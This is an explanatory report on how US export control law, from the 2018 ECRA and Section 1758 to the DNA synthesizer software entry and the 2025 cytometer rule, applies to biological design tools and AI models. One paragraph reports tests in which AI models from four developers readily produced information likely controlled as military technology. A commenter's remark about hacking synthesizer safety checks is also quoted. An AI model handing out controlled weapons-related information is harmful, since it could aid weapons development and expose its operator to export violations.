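# How US export control law came to cover biological design software and AI models

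## How do US export controls work, and what did the 2018 law and notice change?

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical information may leave the United States and who may receive them. The rules for products with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover machine tools, electronics, toxins, and some equipment and software used in biology.

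Biological design tools are programs that predict or generate biological sequences or structures, such as those of proteins and genes. Most are now AI models trained on biological data. Chemists can use them to design better enzymes, but a recent concern in export control is that others could use them to design more harmful toxins. No US export rule names these tools as a controlled item. Whether the rules cover a particular tool depends on the wording of entries that BIS wrote for other items and on whether the developer has published the tool.

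### From an item to a license

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover far more items than they restrict. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item in the United States and every US-origin item, wherever it is, is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. That status gives BIS jurisdiction but does not by itself create a license requirement. License requirements come from other parts of the rules, usually the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items in technical terms.

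Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 2D352. The 2 stands for materials processing, one of ten categories, and the D stands for software, one of five product groups. Last three digits in the 300s mean that BIS controls the item because of chemical and biological weapons.

An exporter first matches the item to an entry, and the match depends on the entry's exact wording. Many headings end with the phrase "see List of Items Controlled". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains that such a heading is only a summary and the list below it is complete. An item missing from that list falls outside the entry, however similar it is to the listed items.

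The entry then gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and ties each to a column in a second document, the Country Chart. The exporter finds the row for the destination. An X where that row meets one of those columns means the exporter needs a license, unless a license exception applies.

BIS illustrates this with an invented entry, 2A000, and a $10,000 item bound for Chad. The entry has a national security column and an anti-terrorism column. Chad has an X only in the first, but one X is enough to trigger the license requirement. The exporter then looks for an exception. The one for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit is $5,000, but the entry allows another, so the exporter checks whether the shipment meets that exception's conditions.

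Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99. They usually don't need a license, but the exporter still has to check separate rules on embargoed countries, barred parties and weapons-related uses. BIS also uses temporary codes, such as 0D521 for software, for items that it thinks warrant control but has not yet permanently classified.

### Commodities, software, technology and exports

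The EAR divide items into commodities, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines each. Software is a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Technology is information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as its repair, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software and technology. A DNA synthesizer is a commodity, the program that runs it is software, and the engineering drawings for building one are technology. Because software and technology have their own groups on the list, a control on a machine does not automatically extend to a program exported separately. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is outside the EAR.

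Exports include any shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as emailing a file to a colleague in Berlin. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone the code on a screen or explaining a controlled process aloud can count as a release.

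The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and biochemical firms among the typical holders of deemed export licenses, and states that the rule exempts US permanent residents and people with protected status. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A US laboratory can therefore let a visiting researcher from abroad run a controlled program in compiled form without making a deemed export of the software, but giving the researcher the source code is a deemed export.

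### Published material

Much biological software is open source and may therefore fall outside the EAR, in which case there is no need to check it against the control list. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, as given in the eCFR's *Published* as of August 2026, unclassified software or technology is not subject to the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website qualifies, as does presenting it at an open conference or sending a manuscript or dataset to a journal with the intention of making it public if accepted.

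The exclusion has two exceptions. Certain published encryption software stays under the EAR, and so do computer files that are ready to load into a machine to make a firearm or its frame. There is no exception for biology, and how dangerous the software might be does not affect whether it is excluded. Even if an ECCN described a program perfectly, it would not control the program once the developer had posted it, because the EAR would no longer apply.

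The condition about further dissemination limits this. A tool does not clearly meet that condition if its developer releases it only to approved users or forbids users to pass it on.

A related exclusion covers software and technology that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. If a university or company later decides to keep the results proprietary, they become subject to the EAR. BIS can therefore control a closed program even when an open one with the same capabilities is excluded.

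### Section 1758: a route for new technologies

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It gives the President broad authority over exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that ECRA, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiration date.

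Before ECRA, many entries reached the Commerce Control List through multilateral regimes, groups of governments that agree on common lists. The relevant regime for biology is the Australia Group, a forum of 42 countries and the European Union. Reaching agreement takes time, and a technology may be too new for any regime to have considered it. ECRA's statement of policy calls for a regular process to identify such technologies "in addition to" the traditional list updates, drawing on government, industry and academia.

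Section 1758, now section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets up that process. It first directs the President to lead a standing interagency effort with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". These technologies must be essential to US national security and must not already fall into any of the five other classes of "critical technologies" in the law on foreign investment. The departments may use classified intelligence, public information, findings from investment reviews and the advice of BIS's technical committees.

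The agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread to foreign countries. The first and last factors weigh against controlling anything that foreign laboratories can already make or download. The process must also include public notice and comment.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. The Secretary decides how strict the controls are, but must at least require a license for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The law firm Covington told clients in *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018) that this minimum applies to China. The Secretary need not require a license for some ordinary commerce, such as when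 a US company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers.

The Secretary of State must then propose adding the technology to the relevant multilateral regime's control list. If the regime has not added it within three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether national security still justifies a unilateral US control.

Subsection (b)(1) also lets the Secretary impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". A letter can therefore bind a single company without a new ECCN or a published rule, and in 2026 BIS used letters to require licenses for named AI models. But the provision covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that contains the comment period. On a plain reading, an interim control can come before the regulation but not before the identification. The text does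 not make clear whether the public must have had a chance to comment before an interim control is imposed.

ECRA also exempts export control functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that make agencies publish a proposed rule and consider comments before finishing it, and from the parts that let people challenge agency action in court (U.S. Code section 4821, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered any comments. BIS must still notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the EAR. The older Export Administration Act contained the same exemption, but it also stated that Congress intended export rules to be published in proposed form where practicable.

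BIS thus has two ways to control a new technology. It can use its general powers, which is quicker, or it can use Section 1758, which requires it to hold a comment period and seek multilateral agreement. A technology that the agencies identify under Section 1758 also automatically counts as "critical" when the government screens foreign investments in US companies. A company that believes BIS skipped the comment period would have trouble enforcing the requirement, because actions under Section 1758 are also exempt from ordinary judicial review.

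### The notice of November 19, 2018

Three months after ECRA passed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took its first public step under Section 1758 by publishing *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). This is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask for views before it drafts a rule. The two-page notice lists fourteen "representative" categories in which BIS wanted to look for technologies essential to national security.

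The first category in the notice is biotechnology, with four examples: nanobiology, synthetic biology, genomic and genetic engineering, and "neurotech". The second, artificial intelligence, has eleven examples, including neural networks, deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing, and AI cloud technologies and chipsets. The other twelve categories include quantum computing, robotics, hypersonics, brain-computer interfaces and advanced surveillance.

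Neither heading lists software for designing biological sequences. The nearest phrase, "genetic algorithms", refers to a general optimization method whose name comes from evolution. A modern protein design model would fall under synthetic biology by purpose and deep learning by method, but the notice has no category that combines the two.

BIS asked the public seven questions, including how to define emerging technology, what criteria to apply within the categories, where to look for candidates, and which other categories deserved review. It also asked how far the technologies had developed in the United States and abroad, how controls would affect US leadership, and whether there were other approaches, such as judging a technology by its stage of development.

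The notice did not change exporters' obligations. It created no ECCN and no license requirement, and BIS wrote only that it "anticipated" proposed rules for new entries later. The technologies listed in the notice were already subject to the EAR, which restricted exports to embargoed countries and state supporters of terrorism, and for certain end uses and end users. BIS also said that it did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research or to change controls on technology already described on the Commerce Control List.

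The breadth of the categories still alarmed people who worked in those fields. Four university associations asked for more time to comment, arguing that the December 19 deadline was too soon for such a complex subject, according to AAU's *Associations Seek Extension of Comment Period for Proposed Export Controls Rule*. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline to January 10, 2019.

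The universities' joint letter, COGR's *Comments on Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2019), came from five associations that together represented all major US research universities and medical schools. According to AAU's *Associations Comment on Commerce Department's Emerging Technologies ANPRM*, they asked, among other things, that BIS's advisory committee include leading researchers in the technologies under review and university officials who handle export compliance.

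BIO (2019), the biotechnology industry's main US trade association, asked Commerce to assess how each potential control would affect domestic research and the wider life sciences sector before proposing it. It reminded the department that ECRA's policy statement permits controls "only to the extent necessary". On the AI category, however, CSET's *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), a letter from a research center at Georgetown University, described substantial risks to national and global security if democratic countries lost their lead.

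### What became of "emerging" and "foundational"

Section 1758 did not define "emerging" or "foundational" technologies. BIS asked for input on what the terms should cover, first in the 2018 notice and then in a separate notice on foundational technologies in August 2020. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that Commerce had not carried out the law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. The commission had expected lists of technologies in each class, but BIS was adding technologies to the control list one at a time, including software for DNA synthesizers in 2021.

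In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule on four marine toxins, *Commerce Control List* (2022), and used it to stop classifying technologies as either emerging or foundational. The toxins were hard to classify. They occur in nature, so they hardly count as emerging, but new methods of synthesis had made them easier to isolate and purify, and those methods could well count. BIS admitted that sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls, and noted that ECRA did not require it to treat them differently. From then on it would call them all "Section 1758 technologies".

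The same proposal shows how controlling a material can also control knowledge of how to make it. BIS planned to add the toxins to ECCN 1C351, which covers pathogens and toxins. Another entry, 1E001, controls technology for developing or producing anything listed in 1C351, so it would have covered technology for the new toxins without any change to its text. BIS noted that none of the biotechnology comments on the 2018 notice had specifically addressed export controls on marine toxins. In January 2023, it added all four toxins to 1C351 through its *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), describing the step as consistent with Section 1758.

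## Does the 2021 control on DNA synthesizer software reach biological design tools?

ECCN 2D352, which BIS added in October 2021, comes closer than any other entry on the Commerce Control List to describing a biological design tool. It controls software for certain nucleic acid synthesizers, machines that build DNA or RNA from a digital sequence. The entry doesn't cover a design tool that only outputs sequences, but it can cover the same tool if a manufacturer builds it into a controlled machine's software.

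### From the 2020 proposal to the final rule

By 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the more capable DNA synthesizers under ECCN 2B352.j and the genetic material of listed pathogens and toxins under ECCN 1C353. The software that runs the synthesizers had no entry of its own. BIS proposed one on November 6, 2020, after finding that someone could use such software to run a controlled synthesizer and make pathogens and toxins "without the need to acquire controlled genetic elements and organisms". Controls on physical samples are much less effective if a buyer with the right machine can make the samples from a file.

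None of the 36 comments on biotechnology that BIS received in response to its 2018 notice specifically addressed this software. The Australia Group did not list the software, so the new control would have been unilateral unless the group also adopted it. BIS asked for comments by December 21, including on whether the control should be multilateral.

The Australia Group provisionally agreed to list the software at a virtual meeting in May 2021. It then used its silence procedure, under which a provisional decision stands if no participant objects by a set date. The decision became final on August 6, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands controls On Exports Of Software* (2021). BIS published its final rule in the Federal Register (2021) on October 5, and the rule took effect that day.

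This is close to the process Congress laid out in Section 1758. The Australia Group's decision also meant BIS did not have to rely on Section 1758 alone, because BIS can use its general powers to carry out a multilateral regime's decisions.

### The two conditions in the entry

ECCN 2D352 covers only software that meets two conditions. The first is that the software is "designed for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers controlled by 2B352.j", so whether a program meets it depends partly on whether 2B352.j controls the machine.

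The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) reprinted the parameters of 2B352.j. The machine must be at least partly automated and designed to produce, in a single run, unbroken strands longer than 1.5 kilobases (1,500 bases, or letters of the genetic code) with an error rate below 5%. The length limit is more demanding than the error limit, which allows more than 70 wrong letters in a strand of 1,500. Three bases encode one amino acid, so 1,500 bases encode a protein of 500 amino acids. BIS says the protein toxins it controls average 300 amino acids, which take only about 900 bases to encode.

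The Australia Group has since tightened its own version of the control. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), dated October 1, sets a length limit of 0.5 kilobases with no error test and leaves the software wording unchanged. US exporters have to follow 2B352.j rather than the group's list, but if BIS lowers the limit in 2B352.j, 2D352 will cover more software without being amended.

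The 2020 proposal covered software "for the operation of" these machines. BIS did not explain why it changed this to "designed for", though the new wording matches the Australia Group's. The new wording looks slightly wider, because a developer could design a program that prepares files for a synthesizer but doesn't operate it.

The second condition is that the software is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". Because of the "and", software that can design genetic elements but not build them does not meet the condition. The elements need not be dangerous, so software that can design and build the gene for insulin meets it.

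The meaning of "designing" is less clear. A synthesizer's software typically starts with the user's existing sequence, splits it into pieces short enough for the machine to make, and plans how to join them. Many AI design tools start with a desired shape or function and produce a new sequence. On a narrow reading, these tools do not design anything "from digital sequence data", because the sequence is their output. On a wider reading they do, at least when the user gives them an existing sequence to improve. The entry refers readers to the EAR's definitions of "software", "program" and "microprogram", but BIS did not define "designing", "building" or "functional" in the rule.

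### Licenses, know-how and foreign investment

BIS controls the software for chemical and biological weapons and anti-terrorism reasons. Exporters generally don't need a license to send it to Australia Group countries, but they need one for most other destinations, including China. The entry has no list-based license exceptions.

A matching entry, ECCN 2E001, controls technology for developing the software and has the same license requirements. It could cover unpublished design documents or an engineer's explanation of how the program plans an assembly. The heading of 2E001 already covered development technology for almost all the software in its category, so BIS did not have to rewrite it.

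When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the control, many US university and military laboratories were using the software and related technology, so BIS expected applications for deemed exports. It still estimated that the rule would add no more than 15 applications a year, about six of them from small businesses, and that the extra paperwork would cost $230 in total. BIS evidently thought it was controlling a small group of specialized products.

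The rule can also affect a company that exports nothing, because Section 1758 technologies count as "critical" in foreign investment screening. The Federal Register notice explains that items BIS lists for multilateral reasons also count, so synthesizer software qualifies on either ground. A company that develops the software might therefore have to file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which does this screening, when a foreign investor buys a stake. Two law firm notes alerted clients to this possibility, *New Controls on Biotech Software May Restrict Exports, Trigger CFIUS Filings*, by Duffy, Ostrau and Chalat, and Sidley's *New BIS Controls Added for Biotech Software Could Trigger CFIUS Filing*.

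### What the commenters objected to

Only four respondents commented on the proposal. One argued that Section 1758 gave BIS no power to control software. ECRA defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, but Section 1758 refers only to "technology", so the respondent concluded that Congress had left software out on purpose.

BIS answered in the Federal Register that Section 1758 has to be read together with the foreign investment law. That law uses "critical technologies" as a broad term that includes "items" on the Commerce Control List, and those items include software. BIS concluded that "technologies" in Section 1758 has the same broad meaning. It had taken the same position in its August 2020 notice on foundational technologies.

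Both readings are defensible. The respondent could point out that Congress wrote "items" in one place and "technologies" in another, which usually signals a difference in meaning. But BIS's reading fits the statute's purpose better, since it would be odd to create a process for emerging technologies that could cover the know-how behind a new machine but not the machine itself. The question matters for design tools because most of them are software. If the respondent was right, BIS could still control them under its general powers, so the objection is more about procedure than about whether BIS can regulate these tools.

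The respondent also objected to the words "capable of", arguing that they ignore a product's purpose. BIS might therefore control a product for a capability that is unrelated to its main purpose and that the exporter might not even know about. BIS replied that both the US agencies and the Australia Group had settled on this scope. It said a control only on software designed to make pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow", because a weapons program could use ordinary synthesizer software instead.

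BIS did not respond to the point about exporters who don't know what their software can do. But the first condition resolves much of the objection, because "capable of" applies only to software designed for a controlled synthesizer. The phrase can't bring a general biology program under the control. It is still broad within the class of software it covers, because it applies even if the developer's intentions are peaceful.

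One respondent supported the control, warning that benchtop synthesizers could let unskilled people make DNA for a biological weapon. The respondent said that a manufacturer might build a safety check into the machine's software to block dangerous sequences, but that anyone who could easily get the software could look for ways to hack the check. BIS said that the comment supported and expanded on its own reasoning.

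BIS answered the other comments briefly. It responded to a request for multilateral controls by pointing to the Australia Group's decision. It also addressed a worry about trade and research with allies, saying that exports to Australia Group countries generally need no license. One respondent claimed that the State Department's rules on military items already covered the software. BIS said this was wrong because the software is dual-use.

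### Three tools under the entry

The control may cover the software that comes with a benchtop synthesizer. The *Specification Sheet* for one synthesizer, the BioXp 3250, lists fragments of 300 to 7,000 base pairs and error rates of one in 10,000 or better. The machine can therefore make fragments well over the 1.5 kilobase limit with an error rate well under the error limit, so it appears to meet 2B352.j. If its software takes a user's sequence, plans the assembly and runs the machine, the software meets both conditions of 2D352. The manufacturer would then need a license to send an update to a customer in China, even if the customer already had the machine.

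Some benchtop machines make strands too short to be controlled. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, a report by the think tank IFP, lists a $292,000 model from DNA Script that makes strands of up to 120 bases. That is less than a tenth of the US limit and also below the Australia Group's new limit. 2D352 therefore doesn't cover software designed only for that machine, no matter how well the software designs genes.

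The IFP report also notes that a larger BioXp model assembles small DNA fragments rather than synthesizing DNA. The US text reprinted in 2024 covers "assemblers and synthesizers", which seems to include machines that only assemble. The Australia Group's 2025 wording, "synthesizers or synthesizers and assemblers", seems to exclude them. If BIS copies that wording, it could extend the control to shorter-strand synthesizers and remove some assemblers from it, along with the software for each.

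A stand-alone protein design model meets neither condition, because its developer did not design it for a synthesizer and it can't build anything. When a chemist describes an enzyme, the model returns a string of amino acids. To get a physical protein, the chemist still has to translate the string into DNA, then order the DNA or make it on a machine. A model that outputs DNA directly is a closer match for "designing functional genetic elements", but it meets neither condition for the same reasons.

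Whether 2D352 covers a model does not depend on how dangerous the model is. A proprietary model that was excellent at designing toxins would still be outside 2D352. It would be EAR99 if no other entry described it. If the developer had published the model, it would be outside the EAR altogether.

In the third case, a manufacturer builds the same model into the software of a controlled synthesizer. The user describes an enzyme, the model proposes a sequence, and the machine makes the gene. 2D352 covers the combined program because it is designed for the machine and can both design and build genes. This holds even on the narrow reading of "designing", because the program still plans how to build a given sequence. Unpublished technical information for developing the combined program would fall under 2E001.

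The manufacturer's decision does not change the status of the original model, so its developer can export the stand-alone version as before. A version adapted for one controlled synthesizer and sold separately is harder to classify. It arguably meets the first condition, but it can build something only by passing a file to another program. BIS did not address in the rule whether two programs that together design and build should count as one.

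The software entry, 2D352, also leaves out machines that make proteins without DNA. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added automated peptide synthesizers, which chemically assemble short proteins from amino acids, as 2B352.k, but 2D352 refers only to 2B352.j. A program that designed a peptide and ran one of these machines would therefore not meet the first condition of 2D352, although the machine itself might need a license.

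The Australia Group's 2025 list has the same gap and no entry for stand-alone design software. In a statement on the June 2026 plenary, the group's chair reported that participants had updated the control lists and discussed AI, noting "both its benefits and risks", but the chair announced no control on design tools (Australia Group, 2026).

### Could a tool's output be controlled technology?

A sequence that a design tool produces might be controlled even if the tool is not. ECCN 1E001 controls technology for making listed toxins and the genetic elements in 1C353, which include DNA that codes for a listed toxin, genes specific to a listed virus, and certain hazardous genes from listed bacteria and fungi. These elements are physical things, such as plasmids and genomes. A sequence in a computer file is not a genetic element, but it may be information necessary for making one, and therefore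 technology. When BIS wrote 2D352, it referred readers to 1E001 for technology on these genetic elements.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the case for controlling the outputs of AI models of all kinds. The definition of technology depends on what the information is for and does not mention who or what produced it, so a blueprint for a controlled item is controlled whether an engineer or a model drew it. The Law Reform Institute tested this by asking models from four US developers plain questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military items. The tests fell under the State Department's rules and are not evidence about biology. The institute also did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

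The argument would apply to a protein design tool that a company runs as a closed model on its own servers. If a user in China asked for a variant of a listed toxin and the model returned a new DNA sequence that codes for it, the sequence would be technology under 1E001 because it is necessary for producing a genetic element in 1C353. The company would be the most plausible exporter because it decided to give the user access, and it would have needed a license. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

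Scientists have published the sequences of many listed toxins and viruses, and a model that outputs a published sequence has not exported anything subject to the EAR. This does not hold for a new sequence. Just Security also points out that giving a sequence to one user does not publish it, because the public never sees the answer.

A more serious difficulty is that 1C353 relies on a list. A design tool might produce a protein that harms people in much the same way as a listed toxin but is neither that toxin nor a subunit of it. 1C353 would not clearly cover the gene for that protein, so 1E001 would not clearly cover the gene's sequence. The entry also does not specify how far someone can alter a listed toxin before it stops being that toxin. The argument is therefore strongest for close variants of known agents and weakest for new agents, which account for much of the worry about design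 tools.

Compliance would also be difficult in practice. A company would have to classify each output, which can take specialists hours, and know the user's location and nationality, which users can misrepresent. According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs. The lack of guidance makes enforcement hard to predict, but it does not exempt the outputs from the rules.

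Under the existing text, a new and unpublished sequence for a listed toxin is probably controlled technology when a US company sends it to a user abroad. That would not make the model a controlled item, and the company could still offer the model for other work. The argument is much harder to apply to open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights and runs the model in another country produces the sequence there, and the developer never sees or sends it.

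## What did the January 2025 biotechnology rule control, and why did it mention design tools?

In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public whether brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for machines, could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. BIS (2023) then announced a two-day conference on the subject. Neither step imposed a control, but a 2022 inquiry into automated peptide synthesizers led to one. *Section 1758 Technology Export Controls on Instruments for the Automated Chemical Synthesis* (BIS, 2023) proposed controlling machines that could make chains of more than 75 amino acids and produce 100 milligrams at 75% purity in one run. In 2024 the Australia Group chose instead to control automated machines that can make at least one millimole of peptide, and BIS adopted that test that December.

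BIS took 27 months to control peptide synthesizers after its first inquiry. It moved much faster with two other kinds of laboratory instrument. On January 16, 2025, it published an interim final rule controlling them that took effect the same day, without proposing it first or waiting for a multilateral regime to agree.

### The two instruments

The rule (Federal Register, 2025) created ECCN 3A069 for certain flow cytometers, cell sorters and mass spectrometers, and ECCN 3E069 for related technology.

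A flow cytometer measures cells one at a time. A stream of fluid carries the cells past a laser, and detectors record the light each cell scatters and the glow of any fluorescent labels attached to it. Researchers can use a different label for each protein they are studying, so the readings show which of those proteins each cell carries. A cell sorter takes the same readings and uses them to separate the cells.

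ECCN 3A069 covers either machine if it has at least 26 detectors or channels. It also covers machines "specially designed" for spectral analysis, however many detectors or channels they have. These machines record the full spectrum of light from each cell instead of giving each label its own detector.

The mass spectrometers in the entry are paired with liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture before the spectrometer measures the masses of its molecules. The entry covers them only if they are specially designed for top-down proteomics, which analyzes whole proteins. The more common bottom-up method first cuts proteins into fragments, which can make it hard to tell which chemical modifications occurred together on the same protein.

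The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this part of the control more broadly in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), than in entry 3A069 itself. The press release refers to spectrometers specially designed for proteomics in general. Exporters have to follow the entry, which doesn't cover an instrument designed only for bottom-up work. A general-purpose instrument that can analyze whole proteins among other things is harder to classify, and BIS gave no example in the rule of where it would draw the line.

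ECCN 3E069 covers technology for developing or producing the instruments, but not for using them. If an instrument maker in California shows a Chinese engineer its unpublished detector designs, it is making a deemed export and needs a license. A university that teaches a Chinese student to run samples on the finished machine is not releasing technology covered by 3E069.

### From laboratory data to design tools

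The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried mainly about the data that the instruments produce. In its press release, BIS called the instruments "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", which scientists can search for patterns in how molecules, cells and organisms work. For example, a cytometer with 30 detectors that measures a million cells yields 30 million readings.

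In the Federal Register notice, BIS said that those datasets are suitable for developing AI and biological design tools, and that countries of concern could misuse them to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology, and "possibly biological weapons". BIS also warned that biotechnology combined with design tools could make novel weapons easier to design and use.

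With this rule, BIS mostly wanted to keep rival militaries from gaining an advantage through biotechnology, and biological weapons were a secondary concern. BIS controls the instruments for national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons. It did not cite chemical and biological weapons, which is one of its reasons for controlling synthesizer software.

BIS published little evidence for this reasoning. It cited a 2024 US intelligence assessment for the general point that AI and biotechnology are spreading fast and could together create new threats. It did not name the countries it suspected or any model trained on data from these instruments. Protein design models learn mostly from databases of sequences and structures, and much of the sequence data comes from DNA sequencers, which the rule does not cover. Cytometer data are more directly useful for modeling how cells behave.

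The phrase "biological design tools" appears twice in the notice, both times in the preamble, where BIS explains its reasons. The regulatory text mentions neither design tools nor AI. BIS created one entry for equipment and one for technology, but none for software, datasets or models.

The data a controlled cytometer produces are also outside both entries. They are not technology under 3E069, because nobody needs them to develop or produce a cytometer. A US laboratory could run samples on its own machine and email the results to Shanghai without a license under either entry. The rule also would not affect exports of a design tool trained on those results.

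There is still a practical case for controlling the machines, although BIS did not make it in the rule. A developer can take a model or dataset outside the EAR by publishing it, which is not possible with a cytometer. Machines also have to be shipped, and they are much harder to copy than files. But the controls affect only future purchases, so laboratories in China can keep using the machines they already own. They can also download published data and buy new machines from other countries.

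### Which sales need a license

BIS previously controlled both kinds of instrument under ECCN 3A999, which requires a license only for Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea. The new entry requires a license for every destination outside Country Group A:1, a group of mostly US allies and partners. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the controls would apply only to destinations that present a concern, but that is true only if you account for license exceptions.

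The main exception for the instruments is GBS, which lets exporters ship eligible goods to countries in Country Group B without applying for a license. It is not available for Iraq or Pakistan. A separate exception, TSR, covers the technology in 3E069. Exporters cannot use TSR to send the technology to Macau, Iraq, Pakistan or any country under a US arms embargo, and the recipient must promise in writing not to pass the technology on to those places or release it to their nationals.

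BIS applies a presumption of denial to license applications for exports to Macau, countries in Group E (which includes state sponsors of terrorism), and countries, such as China, that are in both Group D:1 (national security concerns) and Group D:5 (arms embargoes). It reviews all other applications case by case, and considers whether the item would contribute significantly to a country's military potential in a way that harms US security.

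Because the policy refers to country groups, BIS can change how it treats a country without amending the rule. In February 2026 it removed Cambodia from Group D:5 but left it in D:1, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Under the text of the biotechnology rule, that change moved applications for Cambodia from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

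The entry excludes some medical devices. To qualify, a cytometer or mass spectrometer must have marketing authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or be exempt from notifying the agency before marketing. It must also be on a list of devices that the law requires manufacturers to file with the FDA. Because the exclusion depends on the device, not the buyer, a Beijing hospital or a military laboratory can buy an FDA-authorized cytometer without a license under 3A069, although separate rules on military users may still apply. The hospital's medical purpose does not exempt the sale of a research model that the FDA has not authorized.

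BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the rule would add about 1,170 licenses a year and 580 hours of paperwork. It had expected 40 licenses a year for peptide synthesizers and at most 15 for synthesizer software. The higher estimate suggests that BIS knew the newly controlled equipment had a substantial export market. BIS did not estimate how many sales US companies would lose.

Suppose that a US company makes a 30-detector cytometer for research and has no FDA authorization for it. The machine has more than 26 detectors, so it falls under 3A069 whether or not it is spectral. The company then receives orders from three countries:

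- **A Country Group A:1 state.** The company does not need a license under 3A069, though the separate rules on buyers and uses still apply.
- **China.** The company needs a license for both national security and regional stability reasons, and BIS will presume that it should deny the application. If BIS does approve the sale, the company must file electronic export information with the government, as it must for any 3A069 shipment to a Group D country.
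- **A third country in Group B, outside Groups A:1 and D and not subject to the special controls on Iraq and Pakistan.** The national security license requirement applies, but the company can use GBS and ship without applying. If the buyer later wants to resell the machine to China, that is a reexport, and it needs a license on the same terms as a direct sale.

If the company removed five detectors from a non-spectral version, the machine would move from 3A069 back to 3A999. The company could then sell it to China without a license under that entry.

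### Objections from industry

BIS accepted comments on the rule until March 17, 2025, under docket BIS-2024-0050. The US-China Business Council, a trade association of more than 270 US companies that do business in China, argued in its *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) that export controls work only if buyers cannot get the same product elsewhere. It said that one Chinese company already advertised a spectral cytometer with 64 channels and another, one with 38. In mass spectrometry, US companies compete with companies that manufacture in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which the association said the rule did not affect.

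The Chinese cytometers are a serious problem for the rule because both have well over the number of channels that BIS itself chose as the threshold. Channel count does not measure accuracy, so US machines may still produce more accurate data and could still be worth restricting. But the association's evidence makes it doubtful that the control can keep large cytometry datasets from Chinese AI developers for long.

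The association also cited a survey of its members, in which 43% said that US export controls had affected them. Of those, 48% had lost sales to Chinese competitors, or about a fifth of all respondents. The survey covered export controls in general, so it does not measure the effect of this rule. The association also has a commercial interest in weaker controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had heard a similar objection in its peptide synthesizer inquiry, where commenters warned that customers would buy from Europe instead. BIS replied in its 2023 proposal that it would seek multilateral controls but could act alone if necessary. It got the Australia Group's agreement before controlling peptide synthesizers, but it acted alone on the instruments in 3A069. Because it used its general powers rather than Section 1758 for those instruments, it did not have to weigh how far the technology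 had developed abroad.

The US-China Business Council asked BIS to suspend the rule indefinitely, or at least for 60 days, and to limit it to products that only US companies make. It also proposed a new license exception for hospitals and medical research, since most buyers use the instruments for civilian work such as cancer research and drug development. Such an exception would weaken the control considerably, because BIS was worried about datasets, and a medical research institute can produce the same datasets as a military one.

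The association also asked BIS to confirm that 3E069 does not cover repairs and upgrades after a sale. The text supports this reading for ordinary repairs, which are neither development nor production. Upgrades are less certain. An engineer who upgraded a cytometer already in China from 24 detectors to 26 would turn it into a machine that the company could not have shipped there without a license.

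### Whether the rule is still in force

BIS issued the rule four days before the Trump administration took office. The new administration froze some pending regulations, but the law firm WilmerHale (2025) told clients that most of BIS's last-minute controls appeared to escape the freeze. The rule was still an interim rule after it appeared in the Federal Register, although FDD's early analysis, *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), described it as "finalized" at that point.

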